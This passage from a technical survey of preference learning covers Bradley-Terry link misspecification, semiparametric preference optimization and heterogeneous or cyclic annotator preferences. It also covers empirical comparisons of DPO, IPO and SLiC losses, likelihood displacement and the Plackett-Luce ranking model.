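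Training with the logistic loss still returns an answer in each case. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that its target is the rewards whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the dataset. DPO has the same target, by Proposition 4 of Azar and colleagues.

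Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar fitted rewards to two sets of simulated preferences over 16 items. One set followed the Bradley-Terry model. The other violated it but had the same best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards. After about 131,000 comparisons, the fitted rewards were close to these shared values in both cases, with root-mean-square errors of 0.10 and 0.07 respectively. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first case and 6.6 in the second. Part of the error in the second case would remain however much data they added.

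How a developer collects data can indicate whether the Bradley-Terry model is plausible. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model holds if and only if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability as a preferred response to its probability as a rejected one. The two responses are clearly not independent when someone writes the preferred one by editing the rejected one, so the model may be wrong for such datasets.

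### One reward with a different link

Suppose the noise difference clusters around 1.5 and −1.5 instead of around zero. Kallus uses a link of this kind in simulations:

F(u) = ½σ(4(u − 1.5)) + ½σ(4(u + 1.5)).

Under this link, the better response wins 56% of the time at a reward gap of 1, 75% at a gap of 1.5 and 94% at a gap of 2. A logistic model converts these percentages into gaps of 0.24, 1.10 and 2.76, so it makes small gaps look much smaller relative to large ones.

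Assuming the wrong noise distribution can put responses in the wrong order. Suppose the true rewards of A, B, C and D are 1.5, 2, 0 and 1, and the dataset compares A with C, B with D, and D with C. The logistic model can fit the preference rates for all three pairs exactly. It then places A 1.10 above C but B only 0.48 above C, although B is better than A. More labels on the same pairs would not correct the mistake.

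A logistic fit ranks responses in the correct order, even when the true link is not logistic, if every response faces the same mix of opponents. A response with a higher reward then has a higher average win rate under any increasing link, and the logistic fit ranks responses by that average. The fit also correctly orders two responses compared only with each other, because the better one wins more than half the time under any symmetric, increasing link.

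### Learning the link with the policy

Other losses also imply a link, so switching to one of them only changes which link is assumed. Kallus's semiparametric preference optimization (SPO) avoids assuming a particular link by treating it as unknown.

The goal is the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most a budget κ. The solution has the same form as before, π\* ∝ π_ref exp(r/β\*), where β\* is the value at which the policy uses the whole budget. The reward gap between y₁ and y₂ is therefore β\*ρ\*, where ρ\* is the best policy's log-ratio difference in favour of y₁. If F is the unknown link, then

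P(y₁ preferred) = F(β\*ρ\*) = Ψ(ρ\*), where Ψ(u) = F(β\*u).

Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the prompt and the two responses affect the choice only through one number, ρ\*. If the network can represent the best policy, one of its possible policies has the right index. Developers can search for that policy by fitting the comparisons, without a reward model or a known link. If the network cannot represent the best policy, the choices still follow a single-index model, but Kallus's guarantees no longer apply.

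When the link is unknown, a change in the link can offset any change in β, so the comparisons do not determine the scale of ρ. The developer sets it using the divergence budget κ instead. After training, the developer divides all the log-ratios by a constant and renormalises the policy, choosing the constant so that the average KL divergence equals κ. This step requires prompts but no labels. For one prompt with two responses that the reference policy makes equally likely, a budget of 0.111 gives the better response a probability of 73%, whatever the scale of ρ was after training.

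An unknown link could also stretch large gaps more than small ones, which rescaling would not undo. Comparisons among three responses can rule this out, because log-ratio differences add up. If annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and A to C 90% of the time, then the gap that produces 90% agreement must be twice the gap that produces 70%, whatever the link. More generally, an increasing distortion m of the gaps would have to satisfy m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v), and the only increasing functions that do are multiples of u.

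This argument requires varied comparisons. Kallus's theorem assumes that gaps of every size in the policy's range occur alongside small gaps of every size, and that all three pairs in each such triple of responses can appear in the data. A dataset can meet this condition with only one pair per prompt if that pair came from a larger set of possible responses. The network then has to combine evidence from different prompts.

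### Three ways to fit the policy

Profiled SPO (PSPO) sorts the comparisons by the current policy's ρ and fits the best non-decreasing curve to the labels. If five comparisons in increasing order of ρ have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Gradient steps then improve the policy's likelihood under this curve, and the algorithm refits the curve from time to time. Kallus proves that the exact version converges to the best policy but does not prove a convergence rate, and warns that its loss surface can be rough.

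Orthogonalised SPO (OSPO) instead predicts each label from the average label among comparisons with a similar ρ. Errors in this average affect the policy only to second order, so an error of 0.1 has an effect on the scale of 0.01. However, OSPO does not require the average to rise with ρ, so reversing the sign of every ρ gives an equally good fit but a policy that favours the worse responses. After training, the developer checks that ρ and the labels are positively correlated, and reverses the sign of ρ if they are not.

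Ranking SPO (RSPO) does not estimate the link at all. It takes one comparison that y₁ won and another that y₁ lost, and checks whether the policy's log-ratio difference in favour of y₁ is larger in the first. The exact method maximises how often this happens. The practical version assumes a symmetric link and applies a logistic loss to every two comparisons i and j in a batch:

log(1 + e^(−(ρᵢ + ρⱼ))),

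where each ρ is positive if the policy has moved towards the preferred response. If the two values are 3 and −1, the loss is 0.127. Under DPO with β = 1, the same comparisons have separate losses of 0.049 and 1.313. Kallus's convergence proof covers the exact method, not this logistic version.

Flexibility can require much more data. For one fairly rich class of policies, ignoring logarithmic factors, Kallus's error bound shrinks as n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO, where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the bound would take 16 times as many comparisons with OSPO and 4,096 times as many with RSPO. These are worst-case guarantees, so they may not predict which method works better in practice.

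### Tests with simulated annotators

Kallus first tested the methods on a problem with 10 possible actions, using 1,000 comparisons per run and 1,000 runs. The link was the two-cluster one above. Each cluster's distance from zero ranged from 0, which makes the link logistic, to 1.5. All the methods earned good rewards with the logistic link at a KL budget of 0.2. As the clusters moved apart, DPO's reward fell. RSPO's reward held up better at first but then fell too, which Kallus attributes to its logistic loss. OSPO was the best method at every distance. PSPO earned less, but its reward changed little.

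The second test used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and two sampled responses to each. A 1.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, and Kallus generated the labels from the score differences using a similar family of links. The methods again performed similarly under the logistic link, and DPO got worse as the link became less logistic. This time RSPO was the most stable SPO method, while OSPO and PSPO were noisy, even though Kallus had mixed 5% of the logistic link into both to stabilize them.

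The language-model test was small. The gradient steps in each run used only 400 comparisons, and Kallus evaluated the policies on 64 prompts from the same set of 5,000, with four repetitions. Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively. Both tests used artificial links, so they show that DPO can suffer when the link is far from logistic. They don't show that human annotators' links are that far from it. A Gaussian link is so close to the logistic one that the mismatch would probably matter much less.

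### Whether the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model needs to rank responses in the same order as the true reward (order consistency), but does not need accurate probabilities. Any increasing transformation of the true reward preserves this order. They assume only that annotators are more likely to label a pair correctly when the reward gap is larger, which holds for both logistic and Gaussian noise.

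Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without seeing the opponent, and using the classifier's log-odds as the reward. They compared this approach with the Bradley-Terry model in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two datasets and six levels of label noise, and report that the classifiers were effective.

Their theoretical guarantee is weaker than the general argument. It ensures that 75% of pairs are in the right order only if the reward model agrees with more than 99% of the labels and annotators are right more than 96% of the time on most pairs. The judges in the summarisation study by Rafailov and colleagues agreed with each other too rarely to meet the second condition.

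Whether the order of the rewards is enough also depends on how the developer uses them. Picking the highest-scoring of several generated answers requires only the order. Training a policy under a KL budget also requires the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, because they determine how far the policy should move from the reference model on each prompt.

Suppose two prompts are equally common, each has two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, and the true reward gaps are 1 and 2. With an average KL budget of 0.219, the best policy gives the better response 73% of the time on the first prompt and 88% on the second. A logistic fit to labels from the two-cluster link ranks both pairs of responses correctly but estimates the gaps as 0.24 and 2.76. With the same budget, the resulting policy gives the better response 56% and 93% of the time. Its improvement in reward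 over the reference policy is 8% smaller than the best policy's, a modest loss for such an unusual link.

The choice of training data can matter more than the assumed noise distribution. Pukdee and colleagues trained the same kind of logistic reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback prompts, with labels from a separate reward model. Accuracy was 74.0% after training on HH, 74.8% on PKU-SafeRLHF, 78.4% on SHP and 82.2% on UltraFeedback itself. The models trained on HH and PKU-SafeRLHF produced larger reward gaps than the one trained on SHP, but their training comparisons covered the differences that mattered in the test less well, and a more flexible link function would not supply the missing comparisons.

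### Annotators with different rewards

A flexible link does not solve the problem of pooled annotators either. Suppose half the annotators have a reward gap of 4 in favour of y₁ and the other half have a gap of −1, so the average gap is 1.5. With logistic noise, the first half choose y₁ 98.2% of the time and the second half 26.9%. The pooled share is 62.5%, from which a logistic fit gives a gap of about 0.51, roughly a third of the average.

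The fitted gap is too small because a single choice gives little information about how strong a strong preference is. If the first group's gap rose from 4 to 8, the average gap would rise from 1.5 to 3.5, but the pooled share would rise by less than one percentage point. If everyone had a gap of 1.5, y₁ would win 82% of the time instead of 62.5%. The same average gap can produce different percentages, so no link function can recover the average from the percentage alone. Kallus's model allows annotators to differ, but only if their deviations from the common reward have the same distribution for every pair.

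Pooling can even reverse the order of an isolated pair. Suppose 30% of annotators have a gap of 4 and 70% have a gap of −1. The average gap is 0.5 in favour of y₁, but y₁ wins only 48.3% of the labels, and the fitted gap is −0.07. Pukdee and colleagues note that the order stays the same whenever the error in an estimated gap is smaller than the gap itself. Here the error is 0.57, which is larger than the average gap of 0.5. In the evenly divided population, the order stays the same because the error is 0.99 and the average gap is 1.5.

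Noisier annotators would correct the order in this example. If the noise doubles, each gap is half as large in units of noise, and y₁'s share rises to 52.9%. The logistic curve is closer to a straight line over these smaller gaps, so the minority's stronger preference counts for more. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), raising the temperature of the annotators' choices from 1 to 2 also reverses DPO's ranking of two responses. The ranking can also depend on how often a third response is sampled. In one case, it reversed when the third response's share of the samples rose from 2% to 4%. The paper attributes both effects to DPO ranking responses by Borda score instead of average reward.

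These reversals are errors only if the average reward is the right target. Some people would defend the majority's choice, because averaging assumes that one person's gap of 4 and another's gap of −1 are on the same scale. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the average as the target and measures the strength of a preference by how quickly a person chooses. Under the paper's model of decision-making, its estimator combines these times with the choices to recover the average preference from anonymous pooled labels. Developers would have to record response times while collecting the labels.

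Another approach is to find the hidden groups and train a policy for each. Raheja and Pochhi report that pairwise labels alone cannot identify such groups, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. For example, half a population may rank A above B above C while the other half ranks them in the opposite order. Every pair then splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone ranked the three responses at random. Full rankings would distinguish the two populations, because B never comes first in the divided one but comes first a third of the time in the random one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise describes a case for collecting three-way or otherwise richer feedback, as well as methods that infer annotators' types while training a policy for each.

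### Preferences that no single reward can represent

Language models often serve as annotators, and their choices can be inconsistent in ways that random noise does not explain. Chawla and colleagues had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four tasks, covering city populations, isotope half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas. They tested a condition that follows from assuming a single reward function and a single increasing link function. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two percentages.

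Nearly every combination of model and task violated the condition by more than noise could explain. The violations remained after controlling for prompt wording and option order. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

For these choices, the test rejects both the single-index model and the Bradley-Terry model, because both use the same link function for every pair. But a violation can occur even when a single reward exists. The divisive poem discussed earlier violates the condition only because its noise is larger than that of the other poems.

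Chawla and colleagues attribute the violations to several consistent rankings within one language model, any of which may determine a given answer. On the moral dilemmas, they estimated the effective number of rankings at 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, the lowest of the models, and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, the highest. The estimate for human respondents was 2.6. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

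A developer who wants to represent cycles directly can replace the single reward with a vector. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, do this with their general preference model. In its simplest form, each response has two coordinates, a and b, and the log-odds that yᵢ beats yⱼ are

aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ.

If b is 1 for every response, the log-odds that response i beats response j reduce to aᵢ − aⱼ, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Three vectors of length 1.265, pointing 120 degrees apart, instead give a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 1.39, or 80% of the time. With enough coordinates, the model can represent any set of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

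The general preference model also needs less computation than a model that reads two responses together. For 100 responses, it computes 100 vectors, whereas the joint model evaluates 4,950 pairs. Zhang and colleagues report that the general preference model had near-perfect accuracy on cyclic preferences, where a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing, and that it consistently scored higher than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench.

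Representing a cycle does not determine which response a policy should give. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, propose maximising the policy's win rate, either against a fixed opponent or in a game where the opponent improves too. In the 80% cycle, a policy facing an opponent that always gives B does best by always giving A. In the game with no KL penalty, both players give each response a third of the time at equilibrium. However, Zhang and Ranganath found that methods that optimise win rate directly performed worse than the theory suggested because they were hard to train. Optimisation success predicted performance better than the choice of objective did.

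## Experiments that compare the losses on language models

A developer choosing between DPO, IPO and SLiC needs to know whether the choice affects the trained model once β is tuned for each loss. Most direct comparisons use the same task, summarising Reddit posts. Their results mostly show that well-tuned losses produce models of similar quality, but differ on how easily training goes wrong.

### Six losses with similar peaks

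Tang and colleagues compared the six losses in their framework in two experiments. In one, they trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on a summarisation dataset and treated its preferences as the truth. They used this model to relabel the training pairs and to judge the trained policies. They also trained a strong policy with an online version of IPO, guided by the same judge, to serve as a fixed opponent. They then measured how often each policy's summaries beat the opponent's on 256 prompts.

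Each run lasted 20,000 steps at one of two learning rates, with an evaluation every 2,000 steps. For each loss, Tang and colleagues swept β over a wide range, including 0.01 and 100 for the logistic loss. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its win rate rose and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation. When they plotted win rate against KL divergence, the six losses gave similar curves, which peaked at about the same height and divergence. The exponential loss peaked slightly higher, but with 256 prompts the sampling error of a win rate can be as large as 3 percentage points.

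The losses differed more in the β that worked best. Tang and colleagues used the 90th percentile of win rates during training to estimate the best performance at each β. On this measure, the squared and truncated quadratic losses did best with β near 1, and the others mostly with β near 10. The logistic result is less certain, because they also report that a β of about 1 gave the best overall performance across training.

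In the other experiment, they trained on the original human labels. A PaLM 2 model compared 2,000 summaries from each policy with those of the fine-tuned model that the policy started from. The peaks were again similar, but almost every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1, so the earlier gap in the best β did not carry over to human labels and a different judge. Policies trained with different losses at β = 0.1 were also closely matched in direct comparisons.

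### Why the losses start out alike

Tang and colleagues explain the similarity with a Taylor expansion. At the start of training the log-ratio difference ρ is zero, and while it stays small,

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) − |f′(0)| βρ + ½ f″(0) β²ρ².

The linear term favours moving the policy towards the preferred response. The quadratic term penalises movement away from the reference policy in either direction. Completing the square shows that, apart from a constant factor and an added constant, the right-hand side equals

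(kβρ − 1)², where k = f″(0)/|f′(0)|.

This is the IPO loss with β multiplied by k. A smooth loss with positive curvature at zero therefore behaves at first like IPO, and k sets how strongly it regularises. The logistic loss has a slope of −1/2 and a curvature of 1/4 at zero, so k is 0.5. The squared loss has a slope of −2 and a curvature of 2, so k is 1. DPO should therefore need twice IPO's β for the same regularisation.

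The table lists k alongside the best β from the experiment that used the preference model as judge. It also gives the margin that minimises each loss on an isolated pair when 60% or 99% of annotators agree.

| Loss | k | Margin at 60% | Margin at 99% | Best β, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.5 | 0.41 | 4.60 | 10 |
| Savage | 0.5 | 0.41 | 4.60 | 10 |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.20 | 2.30 | 10 |
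| Hinge | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Squared | 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 1 |

At 60% agreement the expansion works well, and the logistic margin is twice the squared one. But k does not predict the best β. The exponential loss has the same k as the squared loss, yet its best β was in the same range as the logistic group's. This is because the exponential loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so on near-unanimous pairs the margin that minimises it is more than twice as large as the one that minimises the squared loss. The expansion does not apply to the hinge loss, which is linear around zero and restrains the policy only at its corner. The squared and truncated quadratic losses are the only ones in the table that restrain the margin for both weak and strong preferences.

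The size of the gap does not match either, because a twofold difference in k cannot by itself produce a tenfold difference in the best β. However, the values of β that Tang and colleagues discuss are all powers of ten, so the sweep may have been too coarse to show a factor of two. Still, giving every loss the same β regularises some policies more than others.

The expansion also shows why this regularisation differs from the KL penalty in RLHF. The quadratic term averages ρ² over pairs in the dataset, whereas the gradient of the KL divergence corresponds to the same average over pairs that the current policy would generate. Tang and colleagues tracked the KL divergence and the dataset penalty during training. At first the two rose together, the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 32 and the dataset penalty from about 0.03 to 3. They then became less closely related, especially when β was small.

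### A study that favours the squared loss

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) reached a different conclusion on the same task in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*. They argue that the squared loss should train better policies because its curvature is the same at every margin, while the logistic loss flattens out as the margin grows.

Their guarantee assumes that training brings the expected loss to within ε of its minimum and that the loss has a curvature of at least c over the relevant margins. The average squared error in the policy's margins is then at most 2ε/c. If the dataset covers the responses that the ideal policy would give, a similar bound holds for those responses. This limits the KL divergence between the ideal policy and the trained one to roughly the square root of ε/c, times a factor that depends on how well the data cover those responses.

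With an excess loss of 0.01 and β = 1, the squared loss has a curvature of 2, so the typical error in a margin is at most 0.1. The logistic loss has a curvature of 0.0066 at a margin of 5. If that is the smallest curvature in the range, the typical error can be as large as 1.7 for the same excess loss.

However, the ideal policy in the theorem minimises the chosen loss, so it differs between the two losses. The theorem limits how far training can end up from each loss's ideal policy, but it does not show which ideal policy gives better summaries. It also assumes that some policy in the class can fit the best margin for every pair. For the squared loss, this requires the linear link, which Agarwal and colleagues concede is less realistic than the Bradley-Terry model.

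Agarwal and colleagues tested the two losses on a 770-million-parameter T5 model with human preference labels, and used a Gemini 1.0 Ultra model to compare the results with the starting policy. Both policies improved at a similar rate at first. The logistic policy peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared-loss policy kept most of its gain until the run ended at 20,000 steps. Without a reference policy, the logistic policy still collapsed and the squared-loss policy remained stable, though it did slightly but consistently worse than with the reference.

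By the end of training, ρ averaged 73 under the logistic loss with the reference policy, which means the policy had raised the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by a factor of about 10³² relative to the reference. Under the squared loss, ρ averaged 4.7. That is hard to reconcile with the β of 0.5 used for the main squared-loss results, because the target for ρ would then be 2, and an average of 4.7 would put the loss above its starting value. The average would be plausible at β = 0.1, where the target is 10.

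Several differences in method could explain why this study found a clear winner and Tang and colleagues did not.

| | Tang and colleagues, preference-model judge | Tang and colleagues, PaLM 2 judge | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Preference model | Human | Human |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 and 0.00003 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Best β, logistic | 1 or 10 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 |
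| Best β, squared | About 1 | 0.1 to 1 | No clear difference from 0.1 to 1 |
| Opponent | Strong trained policy | Starting policy | Starting policy |

The learning rate is the most likely cause of the collapse. Agarwal and colleagues used a rate three to ten times as high, and they report tuning only β. They tried three values of β, and the lowest worked best for the logistic loss, so a better value may lie outside that range. But β alone probably does not explain the collapse, since their range matches the one that worked best with the PaLM 2 judge.

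The length of training also matters. At 32 pairs per step, 20,000 steps cover 640,000 pairs, about ten times the number of human comparisons that Zhao and colleagues had for SLiC-HF on the same task. The logistic policy peaked at 64,000 pairs, which would be roughly one pass through a dataset of that size. A developer who trains for a single pass, as is common, would stop near the peak. Tang and colleagues estimate the best performance at each β from the 90th percentile of the checkpoints, so a late collapse has little effect on their estimate.

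The judge may have widened the gap. It was a Gemini model whose prompt stated that it "prefers very short and high quality summaries", and policies trained with DPO tend to write longer responses as training continues. The judge would have penalised the extra length even when the content was good. The two studies are compatible if both losses reach similar peak performance but performance falls less with the squared loss when the learning rate is high and training is long.

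### Comparisons across model sizes

The best evidence on all three losses together comes from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC's hinge loss, with seven values of β for each loss. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset at four points during one pass through the data and again at the end.

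All three losses showed over-optimisation. With weak regularisation, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies performed best after training on only a quarter of the data and then got worse. DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation and generally ended with a lower KL divergence at the same β. At the largest size, its performance declined little or not at all.

Part of IPO's advantage comes from the scale of β. The expansion above implies that the squared loss regularises about twice as strongly as the logistic loss at the same β, so IPO policies should stay closer to the reference. This makes IPO safer for a developer who cannot try many settings, but it does not show that IPO's best policy is better.

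One formula described the rise and fall in win rate for all three losses. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted win rate is d(a − b log d), where a and b are constants. Researchers had used this formula for RLHF with a separate reward model. It fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

A later study, *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025), tuned each method more extensively. It tried at least 24 combinations for each of eight methods, from at least six values of β and four learning rates. The eight included DPO and IPO, which differ only in the function f they apply to the log-ratio difference, but not SLiC. The table shows win rates for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the Reddit summaries, judged by GPT-4o, and for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model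 on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| Method | What the loss acts on | Summaries, 3B | ArenaHard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Difference between responses | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Difference between responses | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Difference between responses | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Difference between responses | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Each response separately | 92.6% | 17.3% |
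| NCA | Each response separately | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Each response separately | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | Each response separately | 87.2% | 13.5% |

On the summaries, DPO and IPO differ by one out of 500. On ArenaHard, they differ by 0.1 points, and each score has a margin of error of nearly 2 points. With Mistral 7B, IPO had the best length-adjusted score on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.

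There was a larger difference between losses that compare the two responses and losses that score each one separately. On ArenaHard, all four methods that compare responses (the upper half of the table) beat all four that score them separately (the lower half). Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so if the kind of loss made no difference, the first group would take the top four places by chance one time in 70. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that losses on separate responses use some of the model's capacity to raise or lower all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't change their order. The difference did not appear on the summarization task, which they consider too easy to reveal it.

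*ConfPO* (2025) likewise reports that, in earlier benchmarks, many DPO variants, including IPO and SLiC, had no consistent advantage over DPO. These results depend on how thoroughly the researchers tuned each method. *SimPER* (2025) and *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) note that the original SLiC loss has two settings to tune, the margin δ and the weight λ of its supervised term. DPO and IPO have only β. Trying every combination of five values per setting takes five runs for DPO and 25 for SLiC, so SLiC is less well tuned when both get the same number of runs.

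### Training metrics and ranking accuracy

In the 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues found that a trained policy's accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor guide to its win rate, even though the losses all aim to widen the margin. They counted a pair as correctly ordered when ρ was positive. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO, the two correlated weakly, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss was no more informative.

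A positive ρ means only that the policy favours the preferred response more than the reference did. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* uses a stricter measure, ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs for which the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models in the study scored below 60% on common datasets. On the AlpacaFarm validation data, Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 42%, or 54% after adjusting the probabilities for length. The unadjusted figure is lower partly because preferred responses are often longer and therefore less probable.

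Perfect training would do far better. If a fraction p of annotators prefer y_w to y_l and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the optimal DPO policy satisfies

π(y_w)/π(y_l) = [π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] · [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the preferred one, which 80% of annotators choose. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the preferred response's relative probability by 4¹⁰, or about a million, making it about 10,000 times as likely as the rejected one. Across a range of β, the median accuracy of this optimal policy for Zephyr was 99%, or 98% after the length adjustment. In practice, DPO rarely reversed an incorrect ranking, and the reference policy's probabilities largely determined the final order.

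A policy with low ranking accuracy can still write good responses. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but moved in opposite directions once the policy was far from the reference. Ranking accuracy is measured on fixed pairs of responses, while win rate is measured on the responses the policy currently generates.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO, hinge and IPO losses can all fall while both responses become less likely, because they depend only on the difference between the responses' log-probabilities. For example, if the log-probability of the preferred response falls from −30 to −35 and that of the rejected one falls from −31 to −40, the gap grows from 1 to 5. The loss may then fall considerably, even though the policy has become about 150 times less likely to produce the preferred response.

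In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the training loss. The lost probability must go to other responses, and the consequences depend on which ones.

They studied the simplest case they could, training models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. Before DPO, they fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers. The table shows the probability of the preferred word before DPO and after its largest drop, averaged over ten prompts.

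| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Before | After | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | "Sure" in other forms, but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | "No" in another form, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | "No" in other forms, but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

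The first row is harmless because a "yes" with different capitalization or spacing means the same thing. In the other rows, some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues found similar results with IPO.

The cause is how a language model represents words. The network turns the prompt into a vector, and each word's logit is the dot product of that vector with a vector for the word. A training step on the preference for "No" over "Never" moves the prompt's vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two words' vectors have in common, including most of their negative meaning.

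For example, suppose one coordinate measures how strongly a word affirms, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. "No" minus "Never" is then +1, so training pushes the prompt's vector towards affirmation. If the vector moves by 2 along this coordinate, the logit of "Yes" rises by 2, while the logits of "No" and "Never" fall by 2 and 4. If the probabilities were 0.05 for "Yes", 0.85 for "No" and 0.10 for "Never", they become 0.76, 0.24 and less than 0.01. The odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 8.5 to about 63, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

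The same effect can undermine safety training. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals to unsafe requests, its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied with the requests.

A falling likelihood is not always a bad sign, though. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses before preference training, so almost any move away from the reference makes those responses less likely on average. In the Pythia experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, win rates first rose as the preferred responses became less likely, then declined.

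A supervised term like SLiC's is one remedy, but Razin and colleagues found that removing the pairs that cause the problem was more effective. They score each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are, relative to the size of the preferred response's representation. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the fall in refusals. A loss can also give each response its own target, as Cal-DPO does, but Cal-DPO scored about 4 points below DPO and IPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' ArenaHard test.

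## Ranked lists and the Plackett-Luce model

The losses discussed so far compare two responses at a time, but many datasets contain several responses to each prompt. An annotator who has read a long prompt can rank four answers with little extra reading, and a reward model can score any number of samples. The Plackett-Luce model, which Luce (1959) and Plackett (1975) introduced independently, extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings of several responses.

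### One choice after another

In the Plackett-Luce model, an annotator builds a ranking from the top. The annotator picks a response from the full list with probability proportional to e^r, sets it aside, picks from the remaining responses by the same rule, and continues until one is left. If y₁ is the response in first place, y₂ the one in second place and so on, the probability of the ranking is

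P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K) = ∏ e^(r_k) / (e^(r_k) + e^(r_(k+1)) + … + e^(r_K)),

where the product runs over the choices k = 1 to K − 1. The last response involves no choice.

Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the rewards are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so response 1 comes first with probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.665. Response 2 then beats response 3 with probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.731. The ranking 1, 2, 3 therefore has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The table gives the probabilities of all six rankings.

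| Ranking | First choice | Second choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.665 | 0.731 | 0.486 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.665 | 0.269 | 0.179 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.245 | 0.881 | 0.216 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.029 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.090 | 0.731 | 0.066 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.024 |

With two responses there is only one choice to make, and the formula becomes e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)), which is the Bradley-Terry model. The two models also agree on pairs within longer lists. Response 1 is above response 2 in the first, second and fifth rankings, whose probabilities add up to 0.731. That is the Bradley-Terry probability for a reward gap of 1, so the third response has no effect on how often the first beats the second.

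### The order of noisy rewards

The same formula follows from adding independent Gumbel noise to each reward and sorting the results, as Ma, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference*, explain. The proof extends the earlier integral for pairs. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the noisy scores. The probability that u₂ exceeds u₃ while both stay below some value s is

∫ e^(r₂) e^(−t) exp(−(e^(r₂) + e^(r₃)) e^(−t)) dt, from −∞ to s,

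which equals

[e^(r₂)/(e^(r₂) + e^(r₃))] × exp(−(e^(r₂) + e^(r₃)) e^(−s)).

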